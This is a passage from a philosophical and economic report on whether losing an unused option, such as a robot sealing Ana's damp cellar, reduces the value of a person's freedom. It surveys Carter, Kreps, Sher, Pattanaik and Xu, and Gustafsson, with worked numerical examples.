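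The more serious concession concerns large sets of options. A person with a hundred options loses almost nothing when one goes, and Carter's measure is supposed to cover everything a person can do, which is far more than a hundred things. The limit that keeps the value of freedom from becoming absurd also makes most single options nearly worthless as freedom. When anything important is at stake, the value of the particular options will decide, as Ronald Dworkin and Kymlicka said it should.

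### Freedom as something that enables value

Pellegrino's own view starts from the rejected fourth step. He argues that a feature can make something better without adding value of its own. He describes a man called Dick, an acute moralist who works out the right thing to do, does the opposite and enjoys it. Most of us think Dick's enjoyment makes the situation worse, but if pleasure always added its own value, it would make the situation slightly less bad. Another example is the silly jokes that friends tell at one another's expense. The same jokes may offend a stranger, but between friends they bring out the trust and affection that make the friendship good.

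According to Pellegrino, freedom works in a similar way. It enables valuable options to contribute their value, or intensifies the value they already have. On this view, Rose's life is better than Vasilij's because a communist life is better for someone who could have lived otherwise. The nine other lives she could have lived add no value, and her freedom has none by itself. A person whose options are all trivial gains nothing from having more of them, so the view avoids the repugnant conclusion.

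Pellegrino moves between two different claims, that freedom *enables* value and that it *intensifies* value. If freedom enables value, a good option has no value until the person has a choice. One of his later rankings implies this, because *c* alone comes out equal to any number of valueless options. But Ludwig's brilliant career, which he never chose, would then be worth no more than Wolfgang's failures, and Pellegrino thinks it is worth more. If freedom only intensifies value, Ludwig's career can be good without freedom and would have been better with it. This claim fits both the cases and the ranking in the table above, where *c* alone comes third.

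It is less clear why freedom should have this effect. One explanation may come from theories on which an activity is good for a person only if it is worthwhile and she endorses it. *Hybrid Wellbeing and the Value of Freedom* discusses Serena Olsaretti's argument that the best way to promote endorsement is to leave people free both to attain valuable things and to forgo them. But Vasilij endorses his life completely, so this can't explain why Rose's is better. It would also make freedom a means to endorsement, and Pellegrino insists that freedom is not a means here, just as a joke is not a means to friendship.

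Carter discusses the related idea that freedom is a condition of other things having value, and counts this as a form of constitutive value, which can be non-specific. Pellegrino replies that a condition of something's value need not be a valuable part of it. The disagreement makes little difference to most choices. If *c* is worth 100 points, Rose's life is worth 110 whether her other options add 10 points or raise the value of *c* by a tenth. The two accounts differ only on how much freedom is worth when the options are better or worse, most clearly when none of them is any good.

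### What follows for the cellar

The rooms in Ana's house are good ones, so Pellegrino's view does not automatically make the cellar irrelevant. He says that greater freedom makes valuable options more valuable. Taken literally, that means the library is slightly better for Ana while the cellar is open, even though she would never use it. But he also says that the relevant difference is between having freedom and lacking it. On that reading, Ana loses nothing when the cellar closes, because she can still choose among four rooms. The second reading is easier to believe. Being able to go elsewhere may make an evening in the library more her own, but without the cellar she could still go to the garden room, the workshop or the store.

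Ronald Dworkin and Kymlicka's position gives a firmer answer, provided that we value the rooms by the best one available to Ana and not by their sum. Suppose the cellar is worth 3 points to her as storage and the store is worth 5. She uses one room at a time and would always choose the store, so her best storage is worth 5 points both before and after the robot seals the cellar. Adding the two values would wrongly count the sealing as a loss of 3 points. Since she loses nothing, the robot may seal the cellar to save itself even the slightest effort.

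A defender of Carter who accepts a limit on the value of freedom would still count a loss. In the illustration, Ana goes from 16 points to 15. But this counts only her rooms. If we counted everything she can do in her life, the loss would be close to zero.

None of the objections in this debate rules out a small and diminishing value for freedom, so they do not prove that the right figure is zero. But the cases that most strongly suggest freedom has value, Rose's and Pontara's, compare having a choice with having none, so they do not support a penalty for the fifth room. So far, Ronald Dworkin and Kymlicka have the stronger argument about the cellar, provided the store is better for everything Ana might come to want.

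## The case from not knowing what people will want

The conclusion that the robot does no harm by sealing the cellar depends on the store being better for everything Ana might come to want. In a real house, whoever judges this could be wrong about the rooms or about Ana, and Ana may change her mind. According to the third position, options matter because of this uncertainty. Their value is instrumental but non-specific, because nobody can tell in advance which option will be useful, so people have a reason to want options in general.

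### From ignorance to the value of freedom

Carter's argument from ignorance draws on John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek. Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who suppress an opinion or a way of living may be wrong about its worth, and that everyone can learn from those who live unusually. Hayek argued in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that nobody can foresee which uses of freedom will lead to progress.

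Suppose one of fifty substances on a chemist's shelf will cure a disease. If she knew which one, she could throw away the other forty-nine and lose nothing. But she doesn't know, so each has a 1/50 chance of being the cure, and she should keep them all, though she has no more reason to keep one than another. Carter thinks our ignorance about how to live gives us a similar reason to value being free to do things we see no particular point in doing.

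But if the chemist learns that ten of the substances are inert, those ten become worthless to her, and the chance for each of the others rises to 1/40. Uncertainty about some options doesn't make every option valuable, so the argument supports keeping the cellar open only if there is some doubt about the cellar itself.

### Neutrality, variety and number

Carter's argument from liberal neutrality starts from what a government may do. If a government compares two laws by counting the worthwhile things each leaves people free to do, it has to decide what is worthwhile, and so it takes sides between, say, a monk and a gambler. To avoid this, it needs a way to compare people's freedom that doesn't depend on who is right about how to live.

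Garnett (2016), in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, lists five reasons for wanting such neutrality:

- **Fallibility:** the government's judgements about value may be wrong.
- **Knowledge:** even a true judgement does not amount to knowledge unless people can challenge it in practice.
- **Progress:** everyone can benefit from what some people discover by trying out different ways of living.
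- **Autonomy:** acting on your own values is part of a good life.
- **Reciprocity:** it is wrong to force people to submit for reasons they can reasonably reject, since you would not accept that treatment yourself.

Autonomy and reciprocity would still matter even if a government knew exactly how everyone should live. Fallibility is the reason that applies most directly to Ana's robot, which may be wrong about what her rooms are good for.

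Garnett does not think these reasons are always decisive. He quotes Kramer's remark that people sometimes misjudge particular freedoms but very often judge them correctly. So he would give some weight to freedom in general and extra weight to freedoms we have good reason to think important, such as freedom of religion.

Two examples suggest that the general part should depend on how varied people's options are, not on how many they have. Suppose you are sure that a blue car is the best way for you to travel, but want a backup in case you are wrong. A train is a better backup than a red car, because whatever you have overlooked about the blue car is probably true of the red one too. Similarly, a state that allowed only heterosexual marriage, but printed the licences in dozens of fonts, would give people many options but hardly any freedom to live differently.

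Garnett still wants to count options, because judgements of variety depend on values. Most people think that someone who can be a poet or a baseball pitcher has a more varied choice than someone who can be a pitcher or a shortstop, another position in baseball. If we sorted jobs by their first letter, the poet and the pitcher would belong together. We sort them differently because of what we care about in a job, and the reasons for neutrality are also reasons not to rely entirely on what we care about. Garnett concludes that the value of a set of freedoms has three parts: the value of the particular freedoms, their variety and their number.

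The argument gives us a reason to doubt any single way of sorting options, but it is less clear that we should respond by counting them. We could instead average over several ways of sorting. The cellar adds nothing to Ana's house if we sort rooms by purpose, since she already has a store, but it adds something if we sort them by whether they are underground. Averaging would give the cellar some value but almost none to the five-hundredth identical can of Coke in a fridge, which a pure count treats like the first. Garnett also concedes that judgements of variety are less controversial than judgements of value. People who disagree about abortion can agree that a choice between contraception and abortion is more varied than one between two packets of contraceptives.

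The car example also shows that a spare option can insure you against being wrong about what you want or against losing another option, and the two are easy to confuse. A red car does little for you if you turn out not to want to drive, but it helps a lot if the blue car breaks down. The cellar is a similar backup for the store. It would help Ana little if she turned out not to care about storage, but a good deal if the store burnt down.

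### Sugden's objection to counting

Before we can count Ana's options, we have to decide what to count as one option. If we list places, she has five, and sealing the cellar removes one. If we list purposes, she can enjoy the garden, read, build things or store things, and sealing the cellar removes none of these. But if we use the second list, we assume that nobody will ever care about being underground.

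Sugden objects that every way of counting reflects somebody's values, and this objection applies to both lists. He concludes, in words Garnett quotes, that measures of opportunity are always "biased against individuality and originality". The objection also applies to Carter's use of space and time, because Sugden can ask why we should describe changes in the world as a physicist would rather than as a biologist or an artist would.

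In his reply, Carter distinguishes a value-free definition from a value-independent one. He also tells Costella that a measure is more neutral the more ethical positions it avoids favouring, and that his own measure need not be highly neutral.

Garnett suspects that this misses Sugden's point. He reads Sugden as claiming that Mill's reasons for valuing individuality require neutrality between all conceivable values, including ones nobody has thought of yet, and that no measure could achieve this. Garnett answers that we value opportunity for particular reasons, and those reasons help determine what should count as an opportunity. People can then argue about which measure is best rather than whether any measure is possible.

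That seems right, but the choice of units still matters. A designer will penalise the robot for sealing the cellar if the list is of places, but not if it is of purposes. The designer would need to defend either list with a claim about what people might want.

### Kreps's model of uncertain tastes

Economists have a more exact way to describe the value of keeping options open. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered a person who ranks sets of options now and will choose one option from her set later. Besides assuming that she can rank all the sets consistently, he used two axioms:

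1. A set is at least as good as any smaller set that it contains.
2. If adding certain options to a set makes it no better, adding them still makes no difference after the set has gained other options.

By the second axiom, if the cellar adds nothing to a house with a store, it also adds nothing to a house with a store and a library. Kreps proved that anyone whose rankings satisfy these axioms ranks sets as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. With the chance of each taste written separately, the value of a set A is

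V(A) = Σₛ p(s) × max u(x, s)

Here *s* is a possible future taste, *p(s)* is its weight, and *u(x, s)* is how good option *x* would be for someone with that taste. For each possible taste, we find the value of the best option in A and multiply it by the taste's weight. We then add up the results.

Suppose Ana will want to read with probability 0.3 and to build things with probability 0.2, and each room is worth 1 for its own purpose and 0 for the other. Ignoring her other possible wants, the library is worth 0.3, the workshop 0.2 and both together 0.5. Having both is better than having either alone, even though she will use at most one. If she were certain to want to read, the formula would make a set of rooms worth only as much as its best room for reading. Ronald Dworkin and Kymlicka's position gives her rooms the same value, so on this model it is correct for a person whose future tastes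 are known.

According to Sher, Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1995 that economists use this kind of model to measure freedom. Arrow still gave the "flexibility" interpretation mild support in *Freedom and Social Choice* (2006).

The formula assumes that people will recognise the best option and take it. The philosopher Peter Vallentyne makes no such assumption, and values a set by how well off a person can expect to be given the choices she is likely to make. Cote illustrates this with Alice, who has an even chance of reading indoors or going for a walk, and an even chance of rain if she goes out. Reading is worth 2 to her, a dry walk 5 and a wet walk 0, so she can expect

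0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 0 = 2.25

If she could only walk, she could expect 2.5, so the option of reading makes her slightly worse off. But if she could check the weather and then choose well, she would walk on dry days and read on wet ones, and could expect 3.5. Options are worth most to people who will learn something useful before they choose. They can harm people who choose badly, which is one way the first axiom can fail as a claim about what is good for someone. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends the model to people who would sometimes prefer to commit themselves in advance.

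### How equal weights produce the counting rule

Kreps's formula takes tastes into account, which a counting rule does not, but it reduces to the counting rule under two assumptions. The first is that there is one possible goal for each option, and under that goal the option has a value of 1 and every other option has a value of 0. The second is that all the goals have the same weight, *w*.

For any set A, a goal's best available value is 1 if its option is in A, and 0 if it isn't. Adding these up and multiplying by *w* gives

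V(A) = w × (number of options in A)

So a larger set always ranks above a smaller one, and two sets of the same size tie. With five rooms and a weight of 0.2 for each goal, Ana's house is worth 1 when every room is open and 0.8 when the robot seals any one of them. Steiner's formula gave the same figures, though Steiner did not mention goals.

Both assumptions matter. Suppose instead that either of two rooms would serve each goal equally well. Five rooms make ten possible pairs, and we can assign one goal to each pair. A house with one room then satisfies 4 of the 10 goals, two rooms satisfy 7, three satisfy 9, and four satisfy all 10, so a fifth room adds nothing. The goals still have equal weights, but counting satisfied goals is no longer equivalent to counting rooms.

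Two people might both rank houses by the number of rooms, but for different reasons. One thinks that having more options is good in itself. The other cares only about satisfying her future goals, and believes she is equally likely to have any of five goals, each of which requires a different room. Because they rank every pair of houses the same way, we can't tell from their rankings which of them values freedom as such.

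This ambiguity extends beyond counting. Sher describes a measure of freedom that gives a value to each attribute an option might have, such as being a way to criticise the government, and adds up the values of the attributes that a person's options make available. The economists Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe showed that such measures are formally equivalent to measures based on uncertain tastes. Nehring's *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework* applies the same theorem under both interpretations.

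### Finding a limit on plausible goals

The claim that options matter because someone may want them rules out almost nothing if we can invent any goal we like. Someone who is attached to the cellar for no reason ranks houses just as she would if she thought she might come to like damp rooms. To say anything definite about the cellar, we need evidence about which goals are plausible, and that evidence must come from something other than how people rank option sets.

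The formula multiplies the chance of a taste by how much is at stake, so a goal with a 10 per cent chance and a value of 4 contributes as much as a goal with a 40 per cent chance and a value of 1. Sadowski (2013) points out in *Contingent preference for flexibility* that the standard models therefore can't separate what people expect to want from how much they would want it. He tries to separate the two by letting a person's choice between sets depend on observable circumstances.

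Dekel and colleagues enrich the choices that people face, and so get a more definite list of tastes than Kreps could. In Sher's account, they do this with sets of lotteries, where each lottery is an option that leads to different outcomes with stated probabilities. But Sher proves that measures based on attributes and measures based on tastes remain formally equivalent even with lotteries. Even with a more definite list, we still can't tell whether its entries are things a person might want or things she values being free to do.

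*Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (Ahn and Sarver, 2013) shows that a person's ranking of sets of options, combined with her later choices from them, can identify the probabilities of her future tastes, provided she anticipates her choices correctly. It also describes what happens when she later discovers tastes she had overlooked, which are the cases Mill and Hayek had in mind. But if the robot seals the cellar, nobody can choose it again, so later choices can't show that sealing it was a mistake.

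How people respond to information is also evidence of why they value options. Suppose we could convince the two people who count rooms that nobody in the house will ever have a goal that the cellar serves best. The one who cares about future goals should stop minding losing the cellar, but the one who values options for their own sake has no reason to change her mind.

### The cellar with goal weights

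Suppose we have good evidence about what people in Ana's position want from a house. At any given time, they want a garden room with probability 0.4, a library with probability 0.3, a workshop with probability 0.2 and storage with probability 0.1. We use these probabilities as the goal weights. The best room for each purpose is worth 1 for that purpose, and the cellar is worth 0.6 for storage. Each room is worth 0 for any purpose other than its own.

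The table gives the value of the house under three sets of assumptions. "Equal weights" is the case above, in which each room has a separate goal. In the last column, the store has a 0.05 chance of being unusable, and the cellar remains usable if that happens.

| Rooms sealed | Equal weights | Evidence-based weights | Evidence-based weights, store may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.998 |
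| Cellar | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.995 |
| Library | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.698 |
| Store | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Store and cellar | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

While the store is certain to be available, sealing the cellar costs nothing, because the formula counts only the best room for each purpose.

If the store may fail, the cellar has backup value. We multiply the weight of storage, the chance of failure and the value of the cellar as a replacement:

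0.1 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.003

The library is worth 0.3, a hundred times as much. The robot would still incur some penalty for sealing the cellar, but sealing it would be justified even if the effort saved were worth only a little.

The cellar's value depends heavily on how long the seal lasts. If the store has a 0.05 chance *each year* of becoming permanently unusable, the chance that it has failed after twenty years is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. The cellar is then worth about 0.038, more than ten times as much as before. But a spare is useless if the same accident destroys both rooms, so a cellar directly under the store would be worth less than one at the other end of the garden.

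The list of goals may also be incomplete. Giving a weight of 0.01 to an overlooked goal that only the cellar could serve adds 0.01 to the cellar's value, which is over three times its original backup value. Small doubts about what people want can therefore easily matter more than small doubts about the store.

The original example rules out both doubts, so the argument from ignorance doesn't support a penalty for a bare option loss. It does support a penalty for losses that appear to be bare, because a robot can seldom be sure that they are. The size of that penalty should depend on how often the robot is wrong about this.

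### What people learn by using an option

In Kreps's model, people find out what they want before they choose, but how they find out is not part of the model. Cote objects that we often find out by choosing. For example, a woman who is unsure whether she prefers opera or ballet may find out by going to a performance. Cote calls the value of what she learns about her own preferences the "diagnostic value" of the option.

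In another of his examples, you know that you enjoy skiing but have never skated. You and your friends have to decide whether to rent a ski lodge or a chalet beside a frozen lake. It may be reasonable to pay for a few hours at the local ice rink first, even if you would probably enjoy a day's skiing more. Even if you turn out to hate skating, knowing that will help you choose.

Cote counts a change in what someone wants only if it is an appropriate response to something she has learnt about the world, the option or her own tastes. Someone who gets drunk and decides to ride a shopping trolley off a roof doesn't meet this requirement, because he has learnt nothing that supports the decision. A person can also learn that an option exists. Someone who has only heard of white, red and rosé wine may stop wanting the white when she discovers orange wine.

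Much of this value is instrumental, since people who know their own tastes tend to choose better. Cote thinks some of it is not, because being a good judge of your options is itself part of living well. In this report's terms, that part would be constitutive value.

Ana might learn how much she minds the damp by spending an afternoon in the cellar. But if a reasonable person would go there to find that out, then the cellar serves a plausible goal, and losing it is not a bare option loss. An option that nobody would try, even out of curiosity, can't teach people about their preferences in this way. Learning that an option exists can also change what people want, even before anyone uses it. Ana already knows about her cellar, though, and will still know about it after the robot seals the door.

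### Sher's two components

If options matter only because we don't know what people will want, they should matter less as we learn more. Sher thinks this view is incomplete. He asks us to imagine a benevolent planner who knows our preferences as well as we do and arranges everything we would have chosen. On a purely instrumental view, we should be indifferent between this and choosing for ourselves, but he does not think we would be.

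He also describes Ann, who feels she must be loyal to the government and so would never criticise it. Everyone knows this, so the freedom to criticise gives her no useful flexibility. Most people would still object to a law that took it away from her. They may object partly because free speech benefits everyone, for example by protecting democracy, whether or not Ann uses it. But Sher argues that this can't be their only reason, because they would go on objecting even if they learnt that this particular law would do no such damage.

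Ann's case is better evidence that some unused freedoms matter than that all of them do. Political speech is important for reasons that do not apply to damp rooms, and a law closing a useless cellar would provoke much less outrage. Ronald Dworkin could accept everything Sher says about Ann.

Sher's model can accommodate this difference. He evaluates a set of options M with a weighted average,

ν(M) = α × instrumental value + (1 − α) × intrinsic value

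where α is between 0 and 1. The instrumental part comes from the tastes that people may have. The intrinsic part comes from the attributes that we think people should have access to, whether or not they will make use of them. Sher proves that the overall value must take this form if it rises with each part, depends on nothing else and satisfies one further condition. The condition is that facing one of two sets at random is worth the average of the two, weighted by their chances.

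Suppose that α is 0.9 and that, as a counting rule would have it, the intrinsic value of Ana's rooms is the share of the five that are open. If the store may fail, sealing the cellar costs

0.9 × 0.003 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0227

Almost nine tenths of this comes from the intrinsic part, though that part has only a tenth of the weight. So adding even a little intrinsic value for the number of rooms will overwhelm a carefully estimated backup value.

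The combined formula has the same mathematical form as Kreps's. It describes an imaginary person with some tastes that the real person doesn't have. In Ana's case, the intrinsic part has the same effect as adding five goals with a weight of 0.02 each, one of which is to be in the cellar and nowhere else. A designer could therefore build a concern for freedom as such into a penalty just by adjusting its goal weights. Anyone who inspected those weights could not tell whether the designer thought that someone might want to use the cellar or that Ana should be free to use it even if nobody wanted to.

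## Whether a clearly worse option adds anything

A designer who values freedom for its own sake still has to decide whether every option counts. Ana's cellar is a hard case because the store is better on every reasonable ranking. Economists have identified the assumptions under which a clearly worse option has value, and philosophers have since debated the consequences of giving up those assumptions.

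### Three axioms that lead to counting

How should we rank option sets by the freedom they offer? Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that three plausible axioms leave only the counting rule:

1. Indifference between no-choice situations: any two sets with a single option offer the same freedom.
2. Strict monotonicity: two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
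3. Independence: adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they rank against each other.

The proof assumes that the ranking is transitive, so that if A ties with B and B ties with C, then A ties with C. A house with only a store ties with a house with only a library, because neither offers a choice. If we add a workshop to both, they still tie, by independence. So we can swap one room for another without changing how much freedom a house offers. Enough swaps will turn any set of rooms into any other set of the same size, so only the number of rooms can matter. By strict monotonicity, two rooms offer more freedom than one. Adding another room to both houses shows that three offer more than two, and so on.

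Weighting all goals equally leads to the same rule, but these axioms don't involve goals, so someone can accept them without thinking that anybody will ever want the cellar.

The cellar gets its value from strict monotonicity, which implies that the store and the cellar together offer more freedom than the store alone, whatever the cellar is like. Without this axiom, all sets of options could offer equal freedom. Cote thinks any plausible measure of freedom should satisfy it, since it seems to require only that having some choice gives more freedom than having none.

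An obvious repair is to restrict the axiom to pairs in which a reasonable person could prefer either option. The restricted axiom applies to the library and the workshop but not to the store and the cellar. Surprisingly, this does not help if we keep the other two axioms:

- The store and the cellar tie with the library and the workshop, because all pairs still tie.
- The library and the workshop offer more freedom than the library alone, because a reasonable person could prefer either.
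- The library alone ties with the store alone.
- So the store and the cellar offer more freedom than the store alone.

Anyone who thinks the cellar adds nothing must therefore also reject either independence or the idea that all no-choice situations tie. There is a good reason to reject independence, which is that how much an option adds depends on what is already there. Adding the cellar to a house with only a library gives Ana somewhere to put things, but a house with a store already has somewhere.

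Pattanaik and Xu saw a related problem: under their rule, a person who can already take a blue car gains freedom when offered a red one. In 2000 they proposed measuring how similar options are, without referring to anyone's preferences. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) instead counts only outcomes that differ in a way relevant to the person, and justifies the count with the same three axioms. These changes deal with near-copies, but an option can be very different from the others and still be clearly worse.

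### The defective gearbox and the unlocked cell

Gustafsson (2020), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, quotes the economist Amartya Sen's objection to counting options. Suppose you can have a good car, and someone then also offers you a similar one with a defective gearbox. You can't do any better than you could before. Sen thought you could reasonably judge that your opportunities had neither improved nor got worse.

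The two cars are so alike that this judgement might be about their similarity rather than their quality. An example from Jones and Sugden's *Evaluating choice* (1982) rules out that explanation. Guards lock a prisoner in his cell every night. One night they tell him that from now on they will leave the door unlocked, but will shoot him if he walks out. Staying in a cell and getting shot are very different, yet it is difficult to believe that the new rule has given him anything worth having.

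Someone who measures freedom by counting options can reply that the prisoner has slightly more freedom, but that the extra freedom does him no good. Gustafsson grants that a clearly worse option may increase the amount of freedom in some trivial sense, and asks whether it increases freedom's intrinsic value.

### Gustafsson's five conditions

Gustafsson argues that if freedom of choice is intrinsically valuable, five conditions should hold:

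1. Diversity: if a reasonable person could prefer either of two options, having both offers better freedom of choice than having only one.
2. Dominated options: adding options that are clearly worse than one already in the set does not improve the freedom of choice it offers.
3. Harmless additions: adding options never makes the freedom of choice worse.
4. Parity: no situation without a choice offers better freedom of choice than another such situation.
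5. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B in this respect, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

"Better" here refers only to the intrinsic value of freedom of choice. A person with no choice may still be much better off in other ways.

An example from Sen supports the diversity condition. Two people are starving, one because she has no food and the other because she is fasting for religious reasons and could eat if she chose. Sen thinks the second person is better off overall. Gustafsson defends parity by arguing that people without a choice have no freedom of choice, so they can't differ in how much of it they have, and therefore can't differ in its value.

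To show that the five conditions conflict, he considers three ways of dealing with insurance. You can buy it, skip it or get it free. A cautious person might prefer buying to skipping, and someone short of money might prefer skipping to buying, but any reasonable person would rather have the insurance free. If we write each option set in braces, the argument runs as follows:

1. {buy, skip, free} is at least as good as {free}, because additions are harmless.
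2. {buy, skip, free} is no better than {free}, because getting the insurance free dominates the other two options.
3. So {free} and {buy, skip, free} are equally good.
4. {buy, skip, free} is at least as good as {buy, skip}, because additions are harmless.
5. {buy, skip} is better than {buy}, because a reasonable person could prefer either option.
6. So, by transitivity, {free} is better than {buy}.
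7. But by parity {free} is not better than {buy}, because neither offers a choice.

The last two steps contradict each other. Of the five conditions, only diversity implies that some sets offer more valuable freedom of choice than others. The other four all hold if every set scores zero, so Gustafsson rejects diversity and concludes that freedom of choice has no intrinsic value.

Sugden objected that this method might prove too much. Kenneth Arrow showed that no voting system can satisfy a certain list of attractive conditions, and a similar argument would show that democracy has no intrinsic value. Gustafsson is willing to accept that democracy is valuable only for its effects. He also doubts that we have reason to accept all of Arrow's conditions. This is the better answer, because doubt about any one condition weakens the whole argument.

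### Two ideas of valuable choice

Jones and Sugden had proved a similar theorem almost forty years earlier. They assumed that an option adds value if, and only if, a reasonable person could prefer it to everything already in the set. They also assumed that all situations without a choice have equal value. In the prisoner's case, having both options is better than having to get shot, because a reasonable person could prefer staying in the cell. But having both is no better than having to stay, because no reasonable person could prefer getting shot. So having to stay would offer more valuable freedom of choice than having to get shot, which contradicts the second assumption because neither situation offers a choice.

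Gustafsson thinks a defender of intrinsic value can answer this version. The defender can grant that letting the condemned man stay in his cell helps him, but say this may be only because he gets a better outcome. That reply doesn't work against the insurance theorem, because the theorem's diversity condition applies only when a reasonable person could prefer either option.

Jones and Sugden thought the conditions conflict because we mix two ideas of what makes a choice valuable. We may care whether a set of options can satisfy many different reasonable preferences, or whether it requires people to make significant choices. They did not conclude that freedom of choice lacks intrinsic value.

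The two ideas give different results in an invented example. Suppose a person is equally likely to be cautious or short of money. Free insurance is worth 10 to her either way. Buying insurance is worth 9 if she is cautious and 2 if she is short of money, while skipping it is worth 2 if she is cautious and 9 if she is short of money. The middle column of the table gives the value of her best available option, averaged over the two cases, as in Kreps's formula. The last column gives the number of options in the set that some reasonable person would choose. A number above 1 means there is a significant choice to make.

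| Option set | Average value of the best option | Options a reasonable person might choose |
|---|---|---|
| {buy} | 5.5 | 1 |
| {buy, skip} | 9 | 2 |
| {free} | 10 | 1 |
| {buy, skip, free} | 10 | 1 |

If we care about satisfying preferences, the parity condition fails, because {free} scores higher than {buy}. If we care about significant choices, the harmless additions condition fails, because the offer of free insurance leaves nothing to think about. Each idea satisfies the other four conditions in this example, which explains why all five look right individually.

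Gustafsson replies that separating the two ideas doesn't remove the problem, because the overall intrinsic value of freedom of choice combines both and should itself satisfy the five conditions. But if we accept parts of this value for different reasons, it's unclear why the total should satisfy every condition. In the table, adding the two columns still gives {free} a higher score than {buy}.

His argument for parity is a stronger answer. The power to satisfy preferences can differ between two people who have no choice, so it can't be the value of having a choice. That leaves the idea that significant choices are valuable. Whether that idea is right depends on whether a good new option can make someone's freedom of choice worse.

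### Is refusing an option valuable?

Hurka would reject the condition about dominated options. He thinks agency consists in affecting the world and determining facts about it. A person with ten options, one of which is clearly the best, can choose that one and "say no nine times", and she is responsible for those refusals. If she had only the best option, she could not refuse anything.

Gustafsson answers with a case in which you employ someone at a certain salary and then offer her the option of taking any lower salary instead, with no pressure to accept. She now has many more options, but it seems implausible that you have given her anything of intrinsic value, even if the lower salaries differ enough to change how she would live.

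Gustafsson supposes that she ignores the offer and carries on as before, which rules out the reply that her extra freedom is valuable but the offer makes things worse in some other way. A better defence, that the extra value is too small for us to notice, is hard to combine with the earlier reply to Pellegrino. If each further option adds less, the first alternative adds the most. Offering an employee half her salary as an alternative to her present salary, which nobody would accept, would take her from none to 10 of a possible 20 points of freedom-value.

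Gustafsson also has a direct argument that dominated options add nothing, which we can apply to Ana's house:

1. Start with her four good rooms, and add a second store that differs from the first in no way it would be reasonable to care about. This adds nothing to the intrinsic value of her freedom of choice.
2. Let the second store become damp and hard to reach, until it is just like the cellar. Making a room worse does not improve her freedom of choice either.
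3. So the four good rooms and the cellar offer no better freedom of choice than the four good rooms alone.

Cote, who defends Hurka, rejects the first two steps. He thinks even a choice between near-copies makes a person responsible for some tiny difference in her life, and that this responsibility has a little value. When the copies get worse in different ways, her choice can make a bigger difference to her life, so she becomes responsible for more. People also make irrational choices, and we hold them responsible for those too. Someone might be proud of avoiding such mistakes, or might enjoy making a choice that everyone else thinks is silly.

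If Cote is right about this, Gustafsson's proof fails, because it needs the condition about dominated options. But with the figures used earlier for Cote's formula, Ana's freedom is worth 15 when her fifth room is a perfect copy of the store, and 16 when it is the cellar. So a robot that let damp into the spare store would make her freedom more valuable by making one of her rooms worse. Cote could say that she loses more in usefulness than she gains in freedom, but it is still strange to count the damage as a gain of any kind.

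His remark about pride is more persuasive, but only for some options. A gambler who takes his wages home instead of betting them has achieved something, because the bet tempted him. The lower salaries don't tempt the employee, and the damp cellar doesn't tempt Ana. So refusing an option may be valuable when it takes some strength of character, but not in every case.

Many people think Rose, the contented communist, is better off for having nine valueless lives open to her as well, which seems to support Hurka. But we probably imagine that a sensible person could have wanted some of those lives. If each would instead have been a life of constant pain, Rose could still refuse all nine, but it is much less clear that being able to do so would make her life better.

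Another way to resist Gustafsson is to hold that no consistent preference is irrational. Cote notes that many philosophers and economists hold this view, which they trace to David Hume. It implies that no option is clearly worse by every reasonable standard, so the condition about dominated options never applies. Gustafsson answers that we then can't explain why a car with a defective gearbox doesn't improve our freedom of choice.

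Critics of preference-based measures of freedom worry that people may stop wanting what they can't have, so these measures could overlook a real loss. Some theorists therefore use the preferences a reasonable person could have. *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* argues that this is unnecessary, because a person's own all-things-considered preferences still show whether having an option helps her express herself. Ana's own view of the cellar would then matter, but a useless room would not have value merely because she could refuse it.

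### Giving up a different condition

A defender of intrinsic value can accept that dominated options add nothing and instead give up harmless additions, the principle that adding an option never reduces freedom. In 1998 Pattanaik and Xu proposed a rule that counts only the options some reasonable person would rank first in the set. Under this rule, {buy, skip} scores 2 and {buy, skip, free} scores 1, so offering you free insurance reduces your freedom. Cote thinks this is clearly wrong. The offer may make your decision less interesting, but you can still do everything you could do before.

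Gustafsson objects that such a loss could outweigh the benefit of the new option. Suppose people disagree strongly about whether to buy insurance or skip it, but free insurance is only slightly better for each person than whichever of those they prefer. If the choice between buying and skipping offers freedom worth 10 points, adding free insurance reduces that to zero, and getting the insurance free is worth an extra 0.1, then the offer leaves people 9.9 points worse off overall. It would be odd for a liberal to object to giving people another good option on these grounds.

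Sugden is willing to accept part of this result. He thinks the larger set provides more opportunity but less scope for significant choosing, and that hard decisions can develop valuable abilities even if we would rather not make them. Gustafsson replies that this makes hard choices valuable as a means to those abilities, so it doesn't show that they have intrinsic value.

Sen's work suggests giving up parity. Suppose you would choose to read *Cymbeline* on Sunday. In one case somebody orders you to read it, and in another somebody orders you to read the memoirs of a matinee idol. Sen thinks it would be absurd to call you equally unfree in both cases, because in the first you at least do what you would have chosen. If he is right, {free} can be better than {buy}, and the contradiction disappears.

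But you have no choice of book in either case. Gustafsson suggests that Sen is talking about a wider kind of freedom, which includes being able to live as you would choose. Cote reaches a similar conclusion from another of Sen's examples, in which someone orders you to walk home normally in one case and to hop home on one leg in the other. He thinks you walk home voluntarily in the first case but are not free to choose how you get home in either. What Sen describes matters, but to use it against parity he has to change the subject from having a choice to getting what you would choose.

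Kramer denies that any option set has only one member. He argues that if you are free to do something, you are also free not to do it. Even if an unstoppable wall is pushing you along, you can walk or let it push you. Gustafsson avoids the objection by letting a one-option set represent something that happens to a person whatever she does. For example, a government might enrol everyone in free insurance, or enrol everyone and bill them. The theorem needs only these two situations, so Kramer's claim about actions does not affect it.

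Transitivity is also hard to give up. Gustafsson compares "at least as good as" with "at least as tall as", which is transitive because of how such comparisons work. Pattanaik and Xu have suggested that the importance of different features of a choice may depend on a person's values and her society's customs. The ranking could then differ between societies, but that is no reason to change standards halfway through the insurance argument.

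### What the theorem implies for the cellar

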